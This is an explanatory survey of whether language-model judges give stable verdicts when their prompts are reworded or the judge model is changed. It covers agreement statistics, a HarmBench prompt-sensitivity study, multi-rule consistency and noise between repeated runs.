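# Do the Verdicts of Language-Model Judges and Verifiers Survive Rewording and a Change of Model?

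## What a language-model judge is and what it means for its results to hold

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt. Researchers and companies also prompt these models to score, label or compare the output of other models. A model used this way is a *judge*, and the model it assesses is the *target model*. A judge that checks whether a solution is correct is a *verifier*. Judges cost far less than human raters and work much faster, and many published comparisons of language models now rely on their verdicts.

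The practice took its present form in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They collected answers from six chatbots and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with one another (81%). In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) trace the idea further back, to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model's verdicts replace some human feedback.

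A language-model judge measures text by following instructions in ordinary language, which can be worded in many ways and given to many models. Suppose a judge in a safety test labels 12% of a chatbot's replies harmful. That figure is informative about the chatbot only if equally sensible wordings and equally capable judges would have produced roughly the same figure.

### From instruction to recorded verdict

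*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, gives the operation as a formula:

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

Here p is the task, r is the response or responses to it, q is the instruction to the judge, ⊕ joins them into one text, and J is the verdict. The task and the response make up the *item*, which changes from call to call. The instruction q is the *judge prompt*, which normally stays fixed for a whole run.

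The formula leaves out decoding and parsing, though both affect the result. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable piece, which removes most of the variation between runs but not always all of it. The output is text, so a small program called the parser has to find the verdict in it. Zheng and colleagues asked for a short explanation followed by a letter in double square brackets: A or B for the better answer, C for a tie. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, asked for a structured record with one field for the verdict and one for the reason, but 4.6% of the 28,812 replies still could not be parsed.

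How a study counts such failures can change its result. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) sorts every call into one of three outcomes: a verdict, a refusal that the provider flags, or a malformed reply that the parser cannot match to a label. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared passages from COVID-19 research, 1,000 calls yielded 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting the refusals as format failures would have given a format failure rate of 41.7%. Among the calls that were not refused, the rate was 22.4%.

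*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes judging as a pipeline in which the score depends on the choice of items, the judge model, the prompt, the decoding settings and the parser. One of the paper's experiments, a debate between two judges, gives a good reason to include the parser. When a first-round reply did not parse, the software recorded a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened. Some of the large shifts after the debate may therefore come from this default.

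A *configuration* is the combination of judge model, judge prompt, decoding settings and parser. Zhang uses the word for only the model and prompt. The wider sense is safer because two teams using the same model and prompt can still record different verdicts.

### Scores, choices and correctness checks

A *pointwise* judge sees one response and gives it a score or a label. A *pairwise* judge sees two responses to the same task and names the better one or declares a tie. (Some systems show the judge a longer list and ask for a ranking.)

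According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pointwise scoring suits tasks where an absolute value matters, such as grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students. Its weakness is the scale, because typical prompts don't define the difference between a 6 and a 7. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging needs no scale, and according to *EvoRS* (2026) it is often more stable when the candidates differ only subtly. However, it requires more judgements, since ten target models make 45 pairs, and it is open to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. A common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

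Correctness checking differs from both in that the right verdict does not depend on anyone's taste. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. The count fell to 6 when they prompted GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they included in the prompt a reference answer that GPT-4 had worked out separately. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but the prompt mattered a great deal for a judge near the limit of its ability.

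Judges do their work in three main places:

- **Benchmarks.** Arena-Hard, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it, takes 500 hard prompts from the public chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena and has GPT-4 compare each target model's answer with a fixed baseline answer. HarmBench, the safety benchmark in Zhang's study, sends target models 400 requests for harmful material, and a judge labels each reply. The headline result is the share of harmful replies.
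- **Training.** The verdict becomes a reward, the number that the training process pushes the target model to raise. In the simplest version, which *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) sets out as a baseline, the judge's score from 1 to 10 is itself the reward.
- **Selection.** A system samples several answers to one question and a judge ranks them, so that the system can keep the best. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tests judges in this role.

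Random flips in a judge's verdicts may largely cancel out over hundreds of benchmark items, but when the judge is selecting an answer for a user, a single flip can change which answer the user receives.

### A judge prompt and its paraphrase

Bellibatlu and colleagues use these two instructions, among others, to have a judge check a statement:

> Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.

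> Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO.

Each is one *wording* of a judge prompt. Two wordings are *paraphrases* if they ask for the same decision. These two are paraphrases because both ask for the same two labels, YES means the same thing in both, and the statement that follows is byte-for-byte identical.

Other pairs match less closely in meaning. Subasic and colleagues pair a prompt that asks whether a response is "understandable" with one that asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy sentence can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers yes to one and no to the other has not necessarily contradicted itself. An earlier version of JudgeSense, since withdrawn, included a prompt that asked whether a response contained factual errors, so YES meant the opposite of what it meant in the other wordings. A judge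 that answered both wordings correctly was therefore counted as inconsistent. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the prompt rather than the models.

Rewording the instruction is a different experiment from rewording the item being judged, because a changed item gives the judge different evidence and may deserve a different verdict. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. This is evidence about how judges treat needless length, not about how much the phrasing of the instruction matters.

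When the judge model changes, a change in the score is hard to interpret, even if the prompt stays the same. *JudgeBench* (2024) ran one fixed judge prompt on a series of models, which isolates the model, but a new judge may be more capable, have other biases, fail on other items, or produce replies that parse differently. Yang and colleagues call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". Changing models is also a weaker check if both judges belong to one *model family*, meaning models from one developer that share training data and methods, because their errors tend to coincide. If the instruction is reworded while the model and items stay fixed, a changed verdict has fewer possible explanations. Apart from the wording and its effect on parsing, the main one is that judges sometimes give different verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice.

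### Verdicts, rates and conclusions

A result can hold at one level and fail at another. The lowest level is the verdict on one item. The next is the rate or average score over many items, which most papers report. The highest is the conclusion, usually that one target model is better or safer than another.

Suppose a judge labels 100 replies twice, under two wordings of its prompt:

| | Wording B: harmful | Wording B: not harmful | Total |
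|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wording A: not harmful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The harmful rate is 10% under both wordings, but ten verdicts changed, five in each direction. Half of the replies that wording A flags pass under wording B. A researcher who looked only at the rate would miss these changes. They may not matter for a published rate, but they matter a good deal to someone who uses the flags to remove replies from a training set.

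Rewording can also change the rate without changing the conclusion. Zhang ran twelve wordings on a single judge model, and the harmful rate of one target model, DeepSeek V3, varied between 13.3% and 37.5%. That rate was the highest of the six target models under all twelve wordings. Rewording changes how two target models rank only if it shifts their rates by different amounts, and the difference between those shifts is larger than the original gap between the models.

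Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* that the usual tests of judges miss factors that affect a ranking of systems, because they ignore which system produced each response. A judge with many random errors can still rank systems well if there are enough items, but a judge with fewer errors, all in favour of one system, may not. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, count a comparison as a conclusion only if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half, which excludes leads within the range of chance.

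### Measuring agreement: kappa and Kendall's tau

Raw agreement between the two wordings in the table is 0.90, since 5 replies count as harmful under both and 85 as harmless under both. The number looks high, but most replies are harmless, and two wordings that flagged replies at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o stands for the raw agreement and p_e for the level that chance alone would produce. If each wording flags 10% of replies at random, both flag a given reply with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and both pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the two wordings reach less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

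Researchers use kappa in the same way to compare a judge with human raters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the judge and the humans each split their choices evenly between two answers, chance agreement is 0.50, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Agreement figures are comparable only when they cover the same items, and here the raw figure leaves out items that humans called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Ties therefore probably account for much of the remaining drop.

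Kappa is unstable when one label is rare. Suppose a judge flags 2 replies out of 100 under each of two wordings. If the flagged replies are entirely different, raw agreement is 0.96 and kappa is −0.02. If one reply is flagged under both wordings, raw agreement is 0.98 and kappa jumps to 0.49. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its heavily skewed data and reports raw agreement with two alternative indices. One of these, PABAK, fixes chance agreement at one half for a two-label task. For the table above, PABAK would be 0.80, while kappa is 0.44. Both values are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader needs the raw counts to see why they differ.

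For rankings the usual measure is *Kendall's tau*, which compares two orders pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four target models W, X, Y and Z make six pairs. Suppose one wording ranks them W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them W, Y, X, Z. Five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If W drops from first place to last while the others keep their order, three pairs reverse and tau is 0. A complete reversal gives −1. Tau is coarse with so few models, because swapping two neighbours changes it by a third of a point.

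Nine models make 36 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by about 0.06. Han and Kim compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with a human ranking. Tau ranged from 0.89 (2 reversed pairs) to 0.17 (15 reversed pairs). In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, four judges produced rankings much closer to one another, with tau between 0.90 and 0.95. Tau doesn't measure how far apart two models are, so swapping two nearly equal models lowers it as much as swapping two very different ones. Tau can also be high when verdicts change. Across Zhang's twelve wordings, mean tau was 0.89 and mean kappa was 0.62.

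### Why average agreement with humans does not show stability

The 85% agreement from 2023 did much to establish judges as a substitute for human raters, but it doesn't show whether their verdicts survive rewording. In a task with two labels, two wordings can each match the human label on 85% of items and still disagree with each other on 30% of them, if their errors fall on different items. They agree on every item if their errors fall on the same ones.

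Average agreement also depends on how many easy comparisons are included. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for chatbots far apart in quality. The judge therefore agreed with humans least often on close matches, which decide the order of neighbours in a ranking.

A judge can be stable without being accurate. For example, a judge that always answers A gives the same answer however the prompt is reworded. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both repeated their verdicts with a reliability of at least 0.95, yet they had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

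The 2023 study already suggested that wording could matter. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, under each of two prompts that differed only in the names of the two assistants. Claude-v1 gave consistent results across the two orders in 23.8% of cases with the default names and 56.2% with the new names. GPT-4's consistency barely changed, from 65.0% to 66.2%.

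## Rewording the judge of a safety benchmark

Teams that run HarmBench do not all give the judge the same instructions. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, supplies a fine-tuned judge whose prompt excludes vague or very short instances of the requested behaviour. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reprints that prompt. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses one short prompt for HarmBench and five other benchmarks, with which the judge decides whether the reply gives harmful or actionable help. These prompts set slightly different standards, so somewhat different results would be unsurprising. Zhang tested the effect of changing the wording while keeping the standard the same.

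### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang had six target models each reply once to all 400 HarmBench requests. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4-6, then judged all the replies under twelve prompts. Every prompt defined a harmful reply as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in the request.

Zhang's twelve prompts varied in structure and framing, with three wordings for each of the four combinations. Half had the judge split the reply into separate claims and call it harmful if any claim was dangerous, and the other half asked for a single overall verdict against a rubric. Within each structure, half the prompts gave the judge an expert persona and the rest only stated the task.

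DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, a swing of 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). Most of that swing appeared between prompts with the same structure and framing. The judge flagged 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies under a claim-by-claim prompt that addressed it as "an expert in AI safety assessment", and 33.3% under another that addressed it as "a seasoned content safety specialist". This difference, 20.1 points before rounding, is the largest effect of surface rewording in the study.

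The swing was smaller for the other target models, at 18.6 points for GLM-5, 17.1 for Claude Sonnet 4-6, 13.8 for Kimi K2.5, 4.2 for MiniMax M2 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1. The judge flagged few replies from MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 under any wording, so their swings could not be large.

Mean kappa over the 66 pairs of prompts was 0.62. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author, two judge models labelled HarmBench replies under one shared prompt, and their kappa was 0.705 for a two-way verdict. Two judges with one prompt therefore agreed slightly more than one judge did with itself across twelve prompts, though the comparison is rough because the replies came from other target models. Some of the disagreement across prompts may also be random variation in the judge's verdicts, which Zhang could not separate out because no prompt was sent twice.

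### Which target models change places

Rewording changed the ranking of the six target models much less than it changed their harmful rates. The mean tau of 0.89 amounts to less than one reversed pair, out of fifteen, between two typical wordings. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest harmful rate and MiniMax M2 the lowest, though MiniMax M2 once tied with GPT-4.1.

Only two pairs of target models swap in Zhang's table of rates:

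- GLM-5 has a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under nine wordings, the same rate under one and a lower rate under two.
- Kimi K2.5 has a lower harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under eleven wordings and a higher rate under one.

The two pairs of models that switched order were at most 1.8 points apart, or about seven replies. Both pairs include Claude Sonnet 4-6, which was also the judge, so the way it judged its own replies could have contributed to the switch.

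Zhang also reports a resampling test that makes the ranking look less stable. The test draws 400 requests at random, with replacement, 1,000 times, and counts how often at least two of the twelve wordings put a pair of target models in opposite orders. This happened in 84% of draws for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6, 68% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6, 56% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and 52% for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2. However, GPT-4.1 never swaps places with either of its two neighbours in the full data. It ties with each of them under one wording, and random resampling will break a tie against the usual order about half the time. Two models can therefore get a high percentage on this test just because they came very close under a single wording.

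### A shift in strictness, not random scatter

Averaging the six target models' harmful rates in Zhang's table shows where the variation comes from:

| Prompt type | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, with persona | 6.6% | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 10.2% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| Overall verdict, with persona | 12.9% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Overall verdict, no persona | 14.5% | 9.2% | 17.6% |
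| Mean | 11.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |

Wording 3 is the strictest in every row and wording 2 the most lenient. If the order within each row were random, all four rows would have the same order about once in 216 times. Wording 3 also gave the highest rate in every row for each target model except MiniMax M2. The means of wordings 2 and 3 differ by 8.6 points. Asking for an overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim check added only 2.9 points, and dropping the persona added 1.5.

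Zhang suggests that the "seasoned" specialist persona in wording 3 may make the judge stricter. That cannot be the whole explanation, because wording 3 was also the strictest in the two rows without a persona. The printed instructions in those rows differ very little. One tells the judge to "evaluate" replies using a structured rubric, and the stricter one tells it to "determine" whether they contain harmful content based on a rubric. Zhang prints these opening instructions but only describes the messages that follow, so differences in those messages could also explain the strictness.

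A consistent shift does less harm than random scatter when a researcher compares target models under one wording, because most of the rates rise together. It does more harm when the researcher compares results from two papers with different judge prompts, because adding more test items will not average it away. Correlating scores from before and after a rewording, a common kind of check, can also miss the shift. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested a safety judge this way by paraphrasing its scoring prompt, but the correlation would be 1 even if the paraphrase had raised every score by 0.2.

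The same shift complicates Zhang's second experiment, which spread the twelve prompts over three judge models. Claude Sonnet 4-6 received wordings 1 and 2 of the claim-by-claim prompts, MiniMax M2 received wordings 1 and 2 of the overall-verdict prompts, and GLM-5 received wording 3 of everything. Mean kappa fell to 0.47 and mean tau to 0.74. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of replies, against 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4-6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, and so looks like the strictest judge. This experiment cannot separate the judge from the wording, but the single-judge table gives a hint. Claude Sonnet 4-6 flagged 17.0% under wording 3, more than GLM-5 did. GLM-5 may have looked strict only because it received the strict prompts. (A later section takes up the effect of changing the judge model.)

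### How much of the swing comes from copyright

HarmBench sorts its requests into seven categories, and Zhang measured the swing in each:

| Category | Requests | Mean harmful rate | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
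| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The overall rate, averaged over the six target models, varies by 11.9 points, from 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright accounts for roughly 77% to 83% of that variation. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so its swing of 39.6 points can move the overall rate by up to 39.6 × 0.25 = 9.9 points. The other six categories, weighted in the same way, contribute at most 2.7 points in total, which leaves at least 9.2 points for copyright.

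Without the copyright requests, the average harmful rate on the remaining 300 would vary by at most about 3.5 points. That is still noticeable when the average is near 7%, but far below the headline figure of 24.2 points for DeepSeek V3. The calculation is approximate. The category rates imply an overall mean of 9.4%, while the rates by target model average 12.2%, so the two sets of figures may not come from exactly the same verdicts.

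Zhang attributes the copyright result to real ambiguity, for example over whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. The definition of harm in the prompts may add to the problem, because its requirement of "specific, actionable information" suits a request for malware better than a request for song lyrics. Rewording rarely changed the judge's verdicts on cybercrime, even though the mean harmful rate there is almost as high as for copyright and many verdicts could have changed. The zero for harassment is less informative, because the judge flagged no harassment replies under any wording.

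HarmBench's official procedure checks for copyrighted text by hashing, which matches passages against stored originals, rather than by using a language-model judge. A team that follows this procedure instead of sending all 400 replies to a prompted judge would therefore avoid most of the swing that Zhang measured. The official judge for the other categories also has weaknesses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies in the style of a story without changing the judge prompt. Human labels stayed the same, but the share of harmful replies that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 36%.

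### Contested items in other studies

Other research partly supports the idea that verdicts move most where the right answer is debatable. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs on a classification task and reports accuracy between 92.7% and 98.3%. Leniency varied far more, falling from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. The result shows how judges can agree on clear items and still apply different standards to borderline ones, although the long prompt is not a paraphrase of the basic one.

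Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether six judges gave the same verdict on a reply after it was translated into five languages. One group of replies responded to requests about violence and crime, an overt kind of harm. The other involved a more contested kind, giving advice in regulated fields such as finance or helping with automated decisions. The team measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. For verdicts on whether a reply was safe, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 in the violence and crime group. In the advice group it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58, excluding one judge that gave every reply the same label.

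The difference is less clear in raw agreement, which was higher on the advice group than on violence and crime for three of the five remaining judges. Some of them gave nearly every advice reply the same label, which makes alpha, like kappa, unreliable.

### Certified rewrites and deliberate changes of standard

Zhang had no human labels for the replies, so the study cannot show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3. Zhang concludes only that the benchmark is under-specified, not that its results are wrong. The study also has no independent check that the twelve prompts call for the same decision. They share a definition of harm, but a reader might still take one of them as a request for greater vigilance.

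In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), judges read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then labelled the record safe or unsafe. To check that rewording a policy had not changed its meaning, three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the policy's scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it tolerates. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. The study also switched between a strict policy and a lenient one to see how judges respond when the standard itself changes.

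For the four small judges in the main experiment, the equivalent rewrites changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the same prompt was repeated. The 1.1% figure, for GPT-5.4-mini, was not statistically significant. Of the equivalent rewrites, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on three of the four judges, changing up to 9.1% of verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, showed no changes beyond those from repetition.

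The switch from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe. For every small judge, this real change altered at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. These figures do not support Weng and colleagues' description of the responses to real and cosmetic changes as comparable in strength.

Ambiguity did not explain all of the instability. On items whose human labels were the same under strict and lenient standards, equivalent rewrites still changed 2.7% to 6.5% of verdicts beyond the repeat rate.

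In Zhang's results, the rise from 13.3% to 33.3% means that at least a fifth of the verdicts on DeepSeek V3 changed. That is a larger share than any certified rewrite changed in the study by Weng and colleagues, and closer to the effect of a real change in standard. The comparison is loose because the tasks and judges differ, but it suggests that wording 3 led Claude Sonnet 4-6 to apply a stricter test, at least for copyright.

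Replacing the scoring rules altogether can have an even larger effect. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applies the rules of several benchmarks to the requests in one of them, ForbiddenQuestions. The unsafe rate was 97% under ForbiddenQuestions' own rules and about 12% under JailbreakBench's.

### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

A judge prompt can also change without any rewording of a rule, when other rules are listed alongside it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, studies this effect. In one example, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and a chatbot recommends trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violation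 when the same rule was in a list of 57.

The wording of the rule stays the same, but the judge now has to decide about a whole set of rules, so this is a different task and not a paraphrase. The other rules may legitimately affect how the judge reads this one. Courts interpret statutes this way, for example under the whole-text canon, which holds that a provision takes its meaning from the document as a whole. A rule against regulated advice might reasonably seem narrower when the list also includes "No topic is off limits", so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake. Liao and colleagues object that the judge makes these adjustments silently, when the people who write the rules should decide which ones take precedence.

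Their rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The 500 test conversations come in roughly equal parts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations; WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour; and an earlier stress test of model specifications. The six judges were Olmo-3-32B-Think, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

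For a conversation s and a ruleset C, the judge is inconsistent if

Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s), taken over every rule c in C

Here Y_C is the verdict on the whole ruleset and Y_c is the verdict on a single rule in a separate call. A violation counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. The maximum reflects the assumption that breaking any one rule breaks the ruleset.

Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this growth occurs because more rules give more chances for an inconsistency. Suppose a judge flags each rule in 2% of conversations when it sees the rule alone, independently of the others, and flags nothing when it sees the full list. The inconsistency rate would then be 4% with two rules and 68% with 57, even though the judge treats each rule the same way in both cases.

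Verdicts on individual rules are better evidence because they do not build up in this way. Depending on the judge, between 37 and 45 of the 57 rules had a significantly different violation rate inside the full list, and almost all of these differences were towards leniency. Random variation between runs would not favor one direction so heavily. Many of the largest shifts concerned rules of style, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm", but all six judges were also more lenient about a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives it was not given.

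The difference arose from how the judges read each rule when it appeared among the others, rather than from how they combined their verdicts. When they had to record a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the verdicts on the individual rules.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in HealthBench, where a judge checks medical conversations against a list of criteria. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it saw them one at a time or together, but every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. This is roughly consistent with independent changes, since with ten criteria all the verdicts would then match about 30% of the time (0.887 to the tenth power). Repeating the same prompt gave at least 98% agreement, so random variation between runs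 explains little of the disagreement.

### Attempts to make multi-rule verdicts consistent

Liao and colleagues first tried structured reasoning. In one prompt they asked the judge only for an overall verdict, in another they encouraged it to go through the rules, and in a third they required it to record a verdict on each rule. The third prompt reduced inconsistency for Olmo-3-32B-Think, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5.

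Further training had a larger effect. The team rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full ruleset matched the one implied by its original verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency on conversations outside the training set fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the model's full-ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts, so the model mostly became stricter about the full ruleset. Training cannot show that this stricter reading is correct. Liao and colleagues say it would be equally valid to train the single-rule verdicts to match the full-ruleset verdict.

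Liao and colleagues also kept the judge fixed and revised the rules. In a procedure called RuleForge, one model rewrites the ruleset to make it less ambiguous while another searches for cases that remain unclear. They ran it ten times and tested the two rulesets with the best training scores. These made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations newly consistent, and made 4.0% newly inconsistent. Both rulesets state which rules take priority and when some don't apply. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving the judge fewer ways to find a violation. Liao and colleagues advise having people check any revised rules against the original intent.

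When the team told the judges which rules take priority, by restoring the five levels of authority in OpenAI's original document, inconsistency fell for Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, rose for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5, and did not change significantly for Olmo-3-32B-Think. Even when the team counted only missed violations of the highest-ranking rules and reported violations that no single-rule verdict supported, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

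## Separating the effect of wording from the judge's own noise

A judge given the same prompt twice will sometimes change its verdict, even at temperature zero. In a small test reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two fixed answers to each of 50 Arena-Hard questions ten times. Its verdict never changed on 40 of the questions. On the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed about a third of the time, giving an average disagreement rate of 6.4% across all 50. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found far more noise in GPT-4.1, which compared two models' answers to 500 questions from a later version of Arena-Hard. An unchanged rerun altered the win, tie or loss on 21.2% of questions, although the overall score moved by only about one point.

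A researcher who sends each wording only once, as Zhang did with HarmBench, cannot tell these random changes from the effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed JudgeSense to tell them apart.

### Four calls for each item

The latest version of JudgeSense has 880 items in four tasks. All the items come from datasets that people had already labelled.

| Task | Items | Source | What the judge decides |
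|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 | TruthfulQA | Whether a statement is accurate (YES or NO) |
| Coherence | 250 | SummEval | How well a summary holds together (1 to 5) |
| Relevance | 250 | TREC-COVID | Which of two passages better answers a query (A or B) |
| Preference | 130 | MT-Bench | Which of two responses is better (A or B) |

Each task has five wordings, all close paraphrases, and each item uses two of them. For example, one coherence prompt begins "Rate the coherence of this text", and another begins "How coherent is the following text?" Both define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, and ask for only a number.

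Every judge receives an item four times: twice under wording A and twice under wording B. *Repeat agreement* is how often the two verdicts under the same wording match. The *wording effect* is

agreement between wordings − repeat agreement

If a judge agrees with itself on 97% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 91% when the prompt is reworded, the wording effect is the difference, −0.06. This calculation doesn't use the human labels, so it measures stability and not accuracy.

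The 25 judges come from eight developers. They ran at temperature zero, except for one that does not accept a temperature setting.

### What the wording effect measures

Take a single item. Let p_k be the probability that the judge gives label k under wording A, and q_k the probability that it gives label k under wording B. Two calls under wording A agree with probability Σp_k², two calls under wording B agree with probability Σq_k², and one call under each agrees with probability Σp_k q_k. The expected wording effect is therefore

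Σp_k q_k − ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) = −½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²

The right-hand side is minus half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is zero if rewording leaves the probabilities unchanged and negative otherwise, so a positive result can only come from sampling error.

Because the differences are squared, small shifts in probability have little influence on the wording effect. Suppose a judge answers YES with probability 0.6 under wording A and 0.4 under wording B. Its more likely verdict has flipped, but the wording effect is only −½(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04, because two verdicts match 52% of the time when the prompt is repeated and 48% of the time when it is reworded. If the judge always answered YES under wording A and always NO under wording B, the effect would be −½(1² + 1²) = −1.

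A noisy judge can therefore look stable. Imagine a judge with no noise at all, whose verdict flips on 10% of items when the prompt is reworded. Its repeat agreement is 1 and its wording effect is −0.10. Now suppose that noise reverses each of its verdicts with a fixed probability:

| Chance that noise reverses a verdict | Repeat agreement | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | −0.100 |
| 5% | 0.905 | −0.081 |
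| 20% | 0.68 | −0.036 |

The wording flips the judge's preferred verdict on the same items in all three rows, but the measured effect is nearly two thirds smaller in the last row than in the first. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded a pilot in which a wrong decoding setting caused enough noise to hide the whole effect, with no sign of the problem in the judges' output.

To limit this shrinkage, they report results with repeat agreement below 0.90 but do not interpret them. This sets aside 13 of the 100 combinations of judge and task, including six in coherence and five in preference. Some shrinkage remains even so, and in the table above the effect for a judge just over the threshold is still reduced by about a fifth. As a result of the rule, the averages also describe the steadier judges.

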